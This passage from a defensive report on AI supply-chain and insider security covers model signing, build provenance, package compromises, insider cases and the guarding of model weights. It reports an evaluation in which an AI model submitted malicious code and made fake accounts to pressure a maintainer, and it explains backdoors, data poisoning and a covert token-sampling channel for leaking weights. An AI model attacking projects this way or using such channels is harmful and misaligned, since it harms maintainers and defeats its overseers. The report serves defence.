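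Signatures exposed neither attack, because SolarWinds and Jia Tan were both entitled to sign.

### Signing a model

Signing carries over easily because a model is a set of files like any other. The main obstacle has been inconvenience. Hugging Face lets people sign uploads with an older tool called GPG, but Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few do, probably because signers have to look after a key for years.

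Sigstore, a free public service, removes that chore. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to that identity. The signer discards the key after using it, so there is no long-lived key to steal. A public log keeps a record of the signature.

A model release may contain weights in several formats, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard for such releases, hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so someone who downloads only one format can check those files without the rest. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition, recommends signing when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. Google's signing library can also sign checkpoints during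 training, but this is off by default because hashing such large files causes delays.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. This is good evidence that a large publisher can sign its models, but it does not show how many users check the signatures. Signing protects users from a hub altering a model only if they verify the signature and know whose signature to expect, so CoSAI overstates the benefit when it says that signing completely eliminates this risk.

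A fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face copied the real model's description almost word for word and installed malware that stole credentials, according to an advisory from the security firm HiddenLayer quoted by longform.social. It showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thought the number was almost certainly inflated. A signature check would have stopped this only if OpenAI had signed the real model and users had refused unsigned ones.

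### Recording how a program was built

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers the build process. Google based it on its internal rules, published it in 2021 and later donated it to OpenSSF. At build level 1, the developer provides a record of how the program was built, called provenance. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the provenance. At level 3, the service also isolates builds, so that one cannot interfere with another or reach the signing key. A related project, in-toto, supplies a standard format for these records that ties each one to the hash of the file it describes.

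An attack in May 2026 showed why isolation matters. Attackers published 84 malicious releases across 42 packages from TanStack, which makes tools for building websites. A worm then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the project's own analysis, describes three steps:

1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code on GitHub. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges.
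2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of reusable files that TanStack's release process later drew on.
3. When the release process ran, the planted code read a login token from the machine's memory and used it to sign and publish the malicious packages.

The provenance was genuine and named the right repository, build service and workflow, so a user who checked all three would have accepted the packages. Several reports described the provenance as level 3, but according to SLSA, the build service met only level 2, and a level 3 service would have prevented the cache poisoning. A simpler alarm could also have helped, because new packages appeared during the two release runs even though both runs failed.

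A malicious version of Mistral's Python package stole credentials from Linux machines that loaded it. Mistral (2026) found that an affected developer's device was involved but the company's wider infrastructure was not. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), a security advisory, notes that the project had no commit or release run for that version, and that the upload bypassed the normal release process. A user who required provenance from that process could have rejected it. Provenance is thus much better at exposing a package that bypassed the official pipeline than one that came through a hijacked pipeline.

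For a model, the training job takes the place of the build. In 2024 Google was starting to use SLSA's format to tie each model to the account that trained it. SLSA's higher levels are harder to reach because a training run takes weeks, often involves manual adjustments, and may accept new data or code while under way.

Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest three ways to record what went into a run. The software that loads data and saves checkpoints can log every file it handles, but it will miss files that someone opens by another route. Low-level storage logs catch every file access, but it can be hard to tell which model each access was for. A sandbox that blocks undeclared inputs is the most reliable option, provided the company can make every team use it. At a 2025 OpenSSF talk, Marcela Melara of Intel presented Atlas, a project to anchor these records in trusted hardware.

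### Letting only approved builds run

Records and signatures help only if someone checks them. Google's Binary Authorization for Borg makes the check compulsory on Borg, the system that runs programs across Google's data centres. Under its policies, multiple people must have approved the code, an approved build system must have produced the program, and tamper-evident records must identify all the source code. Google designed it so that no employee acting alone could put unapproved code into production.

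The same rule can apply to models. If servers load only weights with the right signatures, an attacker who wants to swap the model also has to defeat the check or get the replacement approved.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate before training and fine-tuning as well as deployment. The gate would check the signatures and provenance of every outside model, dataset and package, scan each for malicious code, and then allow, quarantine or block it. For example, an unsigned model in an unsafe file format would stay in quarantine until someone converted it or supplied the missing evidence.

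This is a proposal without test results. Tan and colleagues plan to measure false alarms and how often staff make exceptions. The exception rate may matter more, because a gate that staff routinely override will stop very little. The rule is probably easiest to enforce inside a large developer, which controls the build system, the signatures and the servers.

### Ingredient lists and pinned versions

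A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. In 2021, Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging tool Log4j, made the value of these lists obvious. Some programs depended on Log4j through as many as twelve layers of other packages, so their owners struggled to find out whether the programs were exposed.

A model's bill of materials also has to cover datasets, base models and adapters. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) recommends a manifest with each data source's origin, version, hashes, token counts and processing steps. It also recommends a tamper-proof record of the mixture, meaning the share of training data that comes from each source. If an insider raises the share from web forums from the approved 5 percent to 15 percent, no data file changes, but the model is trained on three times as much forum text, including any poison in it.

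The list is less useful for repairs in AI than in software. A developer that finds a poisoned dataset in a model's history may have to retrain the model, while a software company can usually replace a bad component and rebuild the program with little effort.

Pinning means specifying the exact version of each component, preferably with its hash, so that a new release cannot enter unnoticed. An attack on LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many companies' language models, showed that many people don't pin their components. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions that stole passwords and keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its release process.

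PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the main registry for Python packages, counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before the registry quarantined LiteLLM. It estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations had no pinned version and took the latest one. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. But at the usual rate of 1,700 installations a minute, that would allow only about 68,000 downloads of any version, so the registry's longer window seems more likely. LiteLLM's official server image pinned its components and was unaffected.

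PyPI also recommends a cooldown, such as refusing any release less than three days old. A three-day cooldown would have lasted longer than this attack, though developers need an exception for urgent security fixes. After the attack, LiteLLM switched to Trusted Publishers, a system that replaces long-lived upload keys with short-lived tokens. In May, the TanStack attackers got around a similar safeguard by using a stolen token immediately.

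Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that on 30 April attackers took over the publisher's account and released two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a popular framework for training models. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), the code appeared to harvest credentials. It was apparently not built to tamper with models, but a training framework has access to the data and weights, so a similar attack could alter either.

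Developers can also pin data. If an image dataset lists each picture's hash beside its web address, developers can detect when someone buys an expired domain and substitutes a different picture. The hash check would also reject pictures that a website had harmlessly resized.

### Model files that run code

Many developers have saved models with pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file, so an attacker can hide ordinary malware in what looks like a set of weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend SafeTensors instead, a format that stores only the numbers and basic information about them.

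Storing weights in a safe format such as SafeTensors is one of the most effective measures to carry over, but it doesn't protect the other files that usually come with them. Aviatrix, a security company, describes an attack from May 2026 that altered a model's tokenizer file to redirect its outputs and potentially leak credentials. The attack worked even if the weights were in SafeTensors. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library that let a malicious model run code even when the user had disabled this.

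Datasets can carry code too. When OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, they used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets and run code on one of the company's machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder then collected credentials and reached several internal clusters over a weekend.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and verified that its software packages were clean. Users had to trust the company's finding about the models unless the publishers had signed them. A publisher's signature lets users check for themselves whether a model has been altered.

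A safe file format stops a model file from running hidden code, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because backdoored weights are still valid numbers.

### Chips and firmware

Server buyers can check that a machine's parts are genuine and that its firmware, the low-level software built into a device, carries the maker's signature. Both checks also work for AI chips. The maker can install a private key in each chip at the factory, and the chip can use that key to prove its identity and sign a statement of its firmware version.

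This would catch a counterfeit chip or altered firmware, but not a backdoor that someone at the manufacturer put into the design, because every chip of that type would have the backdoor and still pass. Comparing results from different makers' chips might reveal a design that corrupts calculations, provided the chips use exact arithmetic like Gensyn's, so that rounding doesn't also make the results differ.

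### One model from dataset to deployment

Suppose a developer trains and publishes a coding model, and a bank fine-tunes it for its own programmers. With all these practices in place, each step leaves a signed record.

| Step | What the record contains | What someone can verify later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset | Sources, collection dates, hashes, filter versions | The stored data matches what the developer listed |
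| Training job | Hashes of the dataset and code, software versions, settings | Which system reported using these inputs |
| Checkpoint | A hash of every model file | Nobody has changed the files since the developer signed them |
| Fine-tune | Hashes of the base model, the bank's data and the resulting adapter | Which base model and data the bank's system reported using |
| Deployment | The approved hashes and the gate's decision | The server loaded the approved files, if its hardware attests to this |

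If an attacker replaces the model on the hub, the bank's signature check fails and fine-tuning never starts. If an insider at the bank swaps the adapter after fine-tuning, the server will not load the replacement.

The training record is weaker evidence than the checkpoint hash. The bank can recompute the hash, but it can verify only who made the training record, which could be false if the training system was compromised. CoSAI says users should choose whose claims to trust, and trust a party less if one of its claims turns out to be false. This works for a company with a reputation to protect, although the bank may not discover a false claim until long after it has deployed the model.

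Suppose the attacker had put poisoned code in public repositories before the developer collected them. The dataset record would still list the repositories accurately, the training job would use the approved data, and the developer would sign the resulting weights. The bank's checks would all pass, even though its model might have a backdoor.

### Why weights are different from source code

A reviewer of source code can see which lines changed. Freund traced slow logins to particular instructions in XZ Utils, and other engineers then worked out what those instructions did. Fine-tuning, however, can slightly change all of a model's billions of weights. A list of the changes would be as long as the model, and nobody could tell from it how the model would now behave.

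Independent rebuilders can also check a software project's official release by building the same source code on their own machines and comparing the results. A clean rebuild of TanStack's packages would not have matched the malicious ones. To do the same for a large AI model, an outsider would need the developer's data and thousands of chips.

Data has no good equivalent of code review. Datasets are too large for people to read, and staff often clean, copy or extend them without giving them a new version number. A software package normally has a maintainer who can sign it and take responsibility for its contents, but many web pages have no identifiable author. A developer can sign a statement that it collected a page on a certain date, but this does not establish who wrote the page or why.

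Good provenance does not guarantee good behaviour in software, as the XZ Utils backdoor showed, or in models. Software buyers can at least inspect the program too. For models, CoSAI suggests signed claims about properties, such as a test score. The signature proves who reported the score, but the model could still have a backdoor even if the score is accurate.

### Does adapting the existing tools go far enough?

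Google is optimistic about existing tools. Chuvakin (2025), in *Same same but also different*, writes that current security measures "should readily adapt to AI". Chaudhuri and colleagues say that Binary Authorization and SLSA address nearly all the risks they discuss, which include data poisoning, and that cataloguing data addresses the rest.

Tan and colleagues object that SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook where training data came from and how a model changes over time. They also argue that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor.

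The two sides agree on more than these statements suggest. Chaudhuri and colleagues exclude the quality of a model's behaviour from their paper, and acknowledge that their data records do not yet show whether anyone has tampered with the data. They rely on data cleaning to remove poisoned data that comes from outside. Chuvakin also warns against applying software threat models to AI without adapting them.

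Software supply-chain tools are well suited to protecting files after a developer has accepted them, especially code, packages and finished weights. They give the developer little help in deciding whether a web page is safe to train on, so "nearly every risk" is too generous a description of what they cover. If a page turns out to be poisoned, the developer can use good records to identify the models trained on it.

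How quickly they can do so depends on how detailed they are, which Chaudhuri and colleagues leave as an open question. A developer could record only a dataset's name, or a hash of every document in it. At 1,150 tokens per document, a dataset of 100 trillion tokens has about 87 billion documents. Their hashes would fill 2.8 terabytes, about as much space as a large model's weights. If the hashes were arranged in a Merkle tree, the developer could prove that a particular document was in the training data by showing about 37 of them, or just over a kilobyte. This works only for exact copies. If the developer had recorded only the dataset's name, it would have to search the full dataset, which is possible only if it kept the version it trained on.

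## Which defences against spies and insiders carry over to AI development?

Most supply-chain tools trust anyone with the right permissions. Banks and intelligence agencies have long had to plan for staff who abuse their permissions, and AI developers can adopt many of the same rules. One known theft and three known cases of tampering show the kinds of abuse these rules need to address.

### Insiders at Google, ByteDance and xAI

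Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helped graphics processors run machine learning efficiently. The job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about Google's AI chips and data centres. The Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), alleges that from May 2022 to May 2023 he copied material into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account.

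Google detected a later batch of uploads in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had pitched his own company to investors in Beijing, and only then searched his network history. It found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer after signing the statement, according to the dates in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

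A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stood. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling, which called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If that description is right, a company with unusually good security failed to notice a clumsy thief for a year and a half.

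The other cases involved tampering. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research project's model training. It said its commercial products were unaffected and that reports of enormous losses were exaggerated. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

At Elon Musk's company xAI, staff changed the system instructions of the chatbot Grok twice in 2025. In February an employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said the employee had not asked anyone to confirm the change. In May someone made a change that led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said this change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process.

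| Case | Theft or tampering | Access the person had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ding, Google | Theft of chip and software designs | Authorised to read the documents for his job |
| Intern, ByteDance | Alleged tampering with training | Worked on the team whose training failed |
| Grok, February 2025 | Tampering with instructions | Could change the live instructions alone |
| Grok, May 2025 | Tampering with instructions | Enough to bypass the review |

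Users noticed both Grok changes quickly. In February they could get the chatbot to display its instructions, and in May its answers were bizarre. A subtler edit to hidden instructions might have lasted much longer.

The law is a weaker deterrent than it looks, especially against tampering. Banerjee and Aarne list criminal prosecution among the things that deter insiders. They note that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved, but that nobody has tested whether computer-crime law covers an employee who uses legitimate access to subvert a model. Ding's case suggests that a foreign government's involvement can be hard to prove. The charges that held up were for stealing trade secrets, and someone who only alters a model may not have stolen any. Each of those counts carried up to ten years in prison, but the judge gave Ding one year minus a day, as Miller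 (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Limiting what one person can do

Least privilege means giving people only the access their jobs require. Google already restricted the documents Ding took to staff whose work involved them, so the rule limited what he could steal but could not stop him. It can do more against tampering, because most people who need to read something don't need to change it. An engineer might consult chip specifications every day without editing them.

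Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. One team could train a model, another sign it for release, a third run the servers and a fourth keep the logs. An insider who trained a backdoored model would then have to get it past the release team. They might manage this without breaking any further rule, since the release team has a good reason to approve the model if it scores better than the current one.

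Two-person approval applies the same idea to a single action, and a developer can enforce it with cryptography. To protect the key K that decrypts the weights, a program picks a random number R of the same length, gives R to one custodian and gives the other K ⊕ R, which combines the two numbers bit by bit. Neither share alone reveals anything about K, but combining them recovers it, so reading the weights requires both shares. To control changes to the weights as well, the servers can refuse any new weights that lack two people's signatures.

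Suppose 20 people can each change the weights, and each has a 1 percent chance of working for a spy agency. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one spy has that power is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

If two people must agree, the attacker needs at least two spies among the 20, which has about a 1.7 percent chance. This assumes that having one spy doesn't make a second more likely, which is optimistic, since an agency that has recruited one employee may well try for another. Assigning the second approver at random helps, because if there are two spies among the 20, a request from one would reach the other only about one time in 19.

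The second person may also help an insider without being a spy. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office in the United States to make it look as if he were there. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* quotes the indictment as saying that Ding asked the colleague to do this. An approver who signs whatever a friend sends is no better a safeguard than that colleague, so the system should show approvers exactly what they are approving and record their decision.

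Two-person approval is easier to apply to changing files than to reading them. Engineers read sensitive files all day, and requiring a second signature each time would bring work to a halt. Changes to the released weights or the system instructions are much rarer. For reading, it makes more sense to require a second person's approval only for unusual actions, such as copying a complete set of weights.

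### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

An insider who can edit the logs can hide either kind of attack. A common defence is a hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the fingerprint after entry n. If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 1,000, every fingerprint from the 500th onwards changes. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the system has to regularly send the latest fingerprint somewhere the administrator cannot change it. Anyone can then detect the forgery by comparing that copy with the log's fingerprint for the same entry.

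In Ding's case, Google monitored certain data transfers, recorded staff activity and had analysts looking for suspicious patterns. The evidence of his uploads was in its records, but investigators did not find it until they had another reason to suspect him, so nobody had to forge a log to hide it. They might have found it three weeks sooner if the December uploads had prompted a search of his full history.

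Logs of changes are easier to check than logs of reading. A program can match each change to an approval and raise an alarm if there is none. It cannot do this for reading, because a thief opens many of the same files that an honest engineer would. The developer can also undo a change it catches, but can never be sure of recovering every copy of a stolen file.

Undoing the change may still leave most of the damage in place. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional 2028 scenario, an AI company takes nine months to discover that its coding model is compromised. By then, government and industry have built so much on code the model wrote that they end up rewriting years of software.

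### Five levels of staff access

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, turns these practices into rules for staff. It assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access the position gives to protected models and critical infrastructure.

| Level | Role | What the developer requires |
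| --- | --- | --- |
| SenL-1 and 2 | Begins with ordinary company access | Background disclosure, confidentiality agreement, criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | More sensitive access | Reports of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | More sensitive still | Verified interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights | Intensive monitoring, special handling rules, restrictions after leaving |

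Staff at every level fill in a form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The developer rescreens them every 18 months at SenL-1, and the interval shortens to 13 months at SenL-5.

Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. The developer logs everything that escorted SenL-4 staff do.

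These rules might not have caught someone like Ding. He worked at Google for three years before the uploads began, so the most thorough check at hiring might have found nothing. Screening every 18 months from his first day would have included a check in May 2022, around the time the uploads began, and the next in November 2023, after the main uploads had ended. Screening every 13 months would have included a check in August 2022, when he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. But he hid that from Google, and the limits on second jobs depend largely on employees telling the truth.

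A team that combines information from different departments would have had a better chance of catching Ding. The standard calls for a team like this, covering computer security, personnel, legal matters and buildings, with the power to suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. His travel, badge records and uploads might each have had an innocent explanation, but would have been harder to dismiss together.

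Thiergart and colleagues concede that a private company's vetting is inherently limited and may not be enough against states. A later version of the rule, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, lets a developer either enter a formal partnership with a government, which would investigate and clear staff under its own authority, or apply the sensitivity levels itself. The task force considers the partnership stronger, but it may need new laws.

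The approval rule's larger weakness for AI integrity is its scope. Thiergart and colleagues emphasise protected models and the keys that secure them, and let each developer decide which other actions need two people. A developer could follow the rule for weights but let one engineer alone edit a data filter or the system instructions. The tampering cases at xAI and ByteDance involved instructions and training runs, so a developer concerned with integrity should extend the rule to both.

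### When the insider runs the company

These rules work best against junior staff. Banerjee and Aarne argue that senior executives are especially dangerous because they can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews meant to check them. They expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities to make executives more tempted to give a very capable model a secret loyalty and use it to sway policy or public opinion. Engineers who train the models also pose a risk, because they have direct access and attract less attention than executives.

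Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents. Volkswagen's is the closest parallel because its cars contained software that reduced pollution only when it detected an emissions test, much as a backdoored model might behave well only under evaluation. These examples show that people in a large company can hide serious misconduct, but not how likely an AI executive is to try it. Secretly retraining a model would probably require help from several specialists, any of whom might refuse or report it.

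A developer can start by removing executives' power to override its controls. If releasing a model takes two keys, someone outside the chief executive's chain of command could hold one of them. The developer can also send log fingerprints to an outside body, so that nobody at the company can alter the logs without detection. Many employees should be able to read the system instructions and the document that sets out the model's values, even if very few can change them, so that staff could see any self-serving line an executive inserted.

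Outside auditors could check that these arrangements work. In Volkswagen's case, university researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, where the software did not detect a test. AI auditors would need to do something similar, such as running unannounced tests on the model that customers use. But an auditor whom the executive can dismiss or silence offers little protection, so auditors would need a fixed term, access that the company cannot withdraw, and the right to report to the board or a regulator.

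The SL5 draft's rules for secure buildings follow the US government's standard for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence, but the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the building instead of a government official. This is a reasonable way to keep out foreign spies, but it is a weak check on the executive the security officer reports to.

### AI agents as insiders

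AI agents now write much of the code at leading developers. The creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reported that AI had written all of his contributions in December 2025, according to Banerjee and Aarne. An agent that edits training code has much the same access as the engineer who assigned the work.

A test in July 2026 showed that a model can carry out the kind of attack that people have used against software projects. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When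 asked separately about such an attack, the model often said it would be harmful.

The institute had given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, so the incident is little evidence of how often an agent would do this in ordinary work. It does weaken the case for relying on a model's answers to questions about right and wrong, since this model's answers did not predict its actions. The model was also an outsider to the project it attacked. A developer's own coding agent would not need fake accounts, because it already has permission to propose changes.

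Some of the rules for people apply easily to agents. A developer can give each agent its own identity and only the access its task needs, rather than an engineer's full access. The developer can also log every command and, as in the SL5 draft, keep the agent's experiments away from the protected weights. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to cover much of the danger from misaligned models, but their first draft has no measures specifically for that danger.

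Vetting carries over poorly to AI agents. They have no employment history or referees, so the nearest equivalent is to test their behaviour. But a model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave differently in each. In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much the models had improved.

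Two-person approval also needs adapting, because two copies of the same model are not independent reviewers. If the model has a backdoor, both copies have it, and the one reviewing the code may approve malicious code that the other wrote. A model from a different developer would be a better second reviewer, though both models might have been trained on the same poisoned data. For changes to weights, data filters, logs or the approval system itself, at least one approver should be a person.

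### Testing the defences and sharing warnings

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise two kinds of red-team exercise, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' infrastructure, and private companies that specialise in machine-learning security would try to poison leading models.

A break-in exercise can test defences against both theft and tampering if the attackers try to change a file as well as copy one. A poisoning exercise takes more care. The attackers could plant a harmless backdoor in a test model to see whether the developer's auditors find it without knowing the trigger. The developer would have to keep this model away from customers. A failed search would be more informative than a successful one, because auditors who miss a backdoor that a contractor planted in a few weeks would probably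 also miss one planted by a state.

Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that the Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where AI developers and national security agencies can exchange warnings. This could be especially useful against data poisoning, because developers collect many of the same web pages. If one company finds a poisoned site, the others can search their own datasets for it. Warnings about people are harder to share, because an unproven suspicion could ruin someone's career, and using personnel records to look for spies already raises serious privacy concerns. Companies can more easily share the methods insiders use, such as Ding's copying of text into a notes app.

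### What the rules cost

These defences slow work down. Engineers wait for approvals, custodians have to be available whenever someone needs to move the weights, and a secure room needs two people even when there is work for only one. Intrusive checks may drive some researchers to a rival that has fewer. Dividing information into compartments also keeps colleagues from sharing useful knowledge.

Delay can be dangerous, because a developer may need to take a deployed model offline at once if it starts to misbehave. The developer could let any authorised person shut a model down but require two people to bring it back online.

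When AI writes the code, human review becomes the bottleneck. If agents propose 1,000 changes a day and a person needs 15 minutes to check each one, reviewing them all takes 250 hours a day, or about 31 full-time reviewers. If only 2 percent of the changes affect weights, filters, logs or access rules, a person can review those 20 in five hours and leave the rest to automated checks. This works only if the changes are sorted correctly, so an agent must not be able to decide which of its own changes need human review.

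Banerjee responds to worries about cost by arguing that AI agents can do much of the engineering, which would make strong security cheaper to build. This is persuasive for tools such as logging systems and approval software, but less so for the delays, since a person still has to read and approve the most sensitive changes, and faster agents will produce more of them. The agents would also be building the controls meant to restrain them, so a developer that uses them this way should have people, or at least a different company's model, check the security code before relying on it.

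## Does protecting weights from theft also protect them from tampering?

Vetting, two-person approval and tamper-evident logs hinder both thieves and tamperers, so a developer that secures its weights against theft also gets some protection against tampering. A developer might secure weights first because the two problems share controls, because stolen weights help an attacker tamper, because weights are the easiest asset to start with, or because later frameworks build on the framework for weights. Each claim is partly true, but a developer could accept any one of them and reject the rest.

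### Which controls serve both aims

Many defences against theft also help protect against tampering. For example, a hardware login key makes it harder for someone with a stolen password to copy a file or overwrite it. RAND's plan for securing weights also includes an integrity check. At SL3, the developer keeps a read-only, hashed copy (a "gold image") of all the software that protects the weights, and frequently compares the software in use with it. RAND notes that developers could extend this check to the whole system, but does not require it.

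| Useful against | Control | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | Access control and two-person approval | Fewer people can copy or change the weights alone |
| Both | Staff vetting | A spy might have come to steal or to sabotage |
| Both | Running only signed code | An intruder's own program cannot run, so it can neither read the weights nor edit them |
| Both | Network isolation | Remote intruders cannot reach the files |
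| Mainly theft | Outbound caps | They slow a large copy going out but do not limit what comes in |
| Mainly theft | Emission shielding | It blocks stray radio signals, which can reveal data but not alter it |
| Mainly theft | Decoy weight files | A thief who opens one sets off an alarm, but a tamperer needs the real file |
| Mainly tampering | Reference hashes | They expose a changed file, but copying a file leaves its hash the same |
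| Mainly tampering | Data screening | It can catch poisoned text on its way in |
| Mainly tampering | Provenance records | They help trace a bad model to its source, but a thief can run the model without them |

Some controls that mainly stop theft are very demanding. Thiergart and colleagues would put the racks that hold protected models in enclosures that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion, but the enclosures would do almost nothing to stop someone from changing a file.

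The shared controls protect integrity only if the developer applies them to changes as well as to copying. One of RAND's interfaces lets researchers fine-tune a model without reading its weights. This protects well against theft, but a malicious researcher could use the interface to train a backdoor into the model. To prevent this, someone else would have to approve the training data and the resulting model.

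A developer's Security Level also does not measure its resistance to tampering. RAND's experts scored an attack as successful if it helped the attacker steal weights, and these scores largely determined which defences went into which level. The experts did not score how easily a crime syndicate could alter a data filter. A company at SL3 can probably stop such a syndicate from stealing its weights, but might not stop it from altering a filter.

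### Small changes get past size limits

Outbound caps work because a thief has to move terabytes. A tamperer usually has to move far less.

| What the attacker moves | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sentence added to the system instructions | About 100 bytes | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 250 poisoned documents (287,000 tokens) | About 1.15 megabytes | 9 seconds |
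| An adapter with 0.4 percent as many weights as the model | 8 gigabytes | 18 hours |
| The full weights | 2 terabytes | 185 days |

No cap that lets a developer work normally would hold back the poisoned documents.

Limits on how fast data can leave a server may not slow a tamperer, who needs to send data in. In RAND's example of a restricted server, staff upload code and data through one connection and receive results through another. Only the outgoing connection has a stated limit, 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, stealing a two-terabyte model would take about 570 years, but uploading a compromised model of the same size over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take less than half an hour.

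Capping incoming data would be impractical for training. A dataset of 100 trillion tokens is about 400 terabytes, which would take a century to arrive at 1 megabit per second. A cap might work on servers that only answer queries, because prompts are small and staff could deliver new weights on encrypted disks. The cap would hinder a model swap over the network, but not a one-sentence change to the system instructions.

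### How stolen weights help a tamperer

An attacker who has stolen a model's weights can build a backdoored replacement, test it privately against published backdoor scanners, and adjust it until it passes. They can also make a working adapter, which is difficult without the original weights because the adapter's matrices have to fit the model's layers and its training depends on the weights it will modify.

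An attacker who has stolen a model's weights still needs write access to the developer's servers to tamper with the deployed model, and a server that checks hashes will reject even a near-perfect replacement. Stolen weights are therefore most useful against a developer that relies on changes in the model's behavior to detect tampering.

Keeping weights secret also makes it harder to exploit subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data, because the two models have to share a base. Banerjee infers that an attacker could exploit it by getting a developer to train on text from a compromised version of the developer's own model. Someone who has stolen the base model can make such a version on their own machines and experiment until the trait carries over reliably.

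But an attacker might not need to steal the weights. In the original experiments, the first model got its trait from a prompt, and any paying customer can prompt a model. If a developer's next model starts from the same base as the one it sells, a customer might be able to produce text that would pass a trait on to the next model. The Phantom Transfer attack, which hides a preference in fine-tuning data, worked even across model families. Keeping the weights secret makes these attacks harder to prepare but does not rule them out.

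### How tampering can leak the weights

Tampering can also lead to theft. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers. An attacker who controls the server's software can use these choices to send out data, such as the weights. For instance, when two words fit almost equally well, choosing one could stand for 0 and the other for 1. The answer still reads normally, and an accomplice who receives it can decode the message. A developer can monitor this channel but cannot close it, because answers have to leave the server.

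*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes replaying answers on a separate, trusted server. The random numbers used to pick tokens come from a seed, so the trusted server can work out which token the model should have picked at each point. If the user received a different token, either someone tampered with the choice or the two machines rounded a number differently. Replaying an answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating it, because the trusted server already has the whole text and can process it in parallel.

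In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, the check limited an undetected attacker to less than 0.5 percent of the data they could otherwise send. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service with about a terabyte of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. They report the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as under 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. If the rate is per token, a billion tokens could produce up to 10 million false alarms at the first rate but only 100,000 at the second.

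The same check could expose a server running a substituted or altered model, because the server's tokens would not match either. The check therefore protects both secrecy and integrity.

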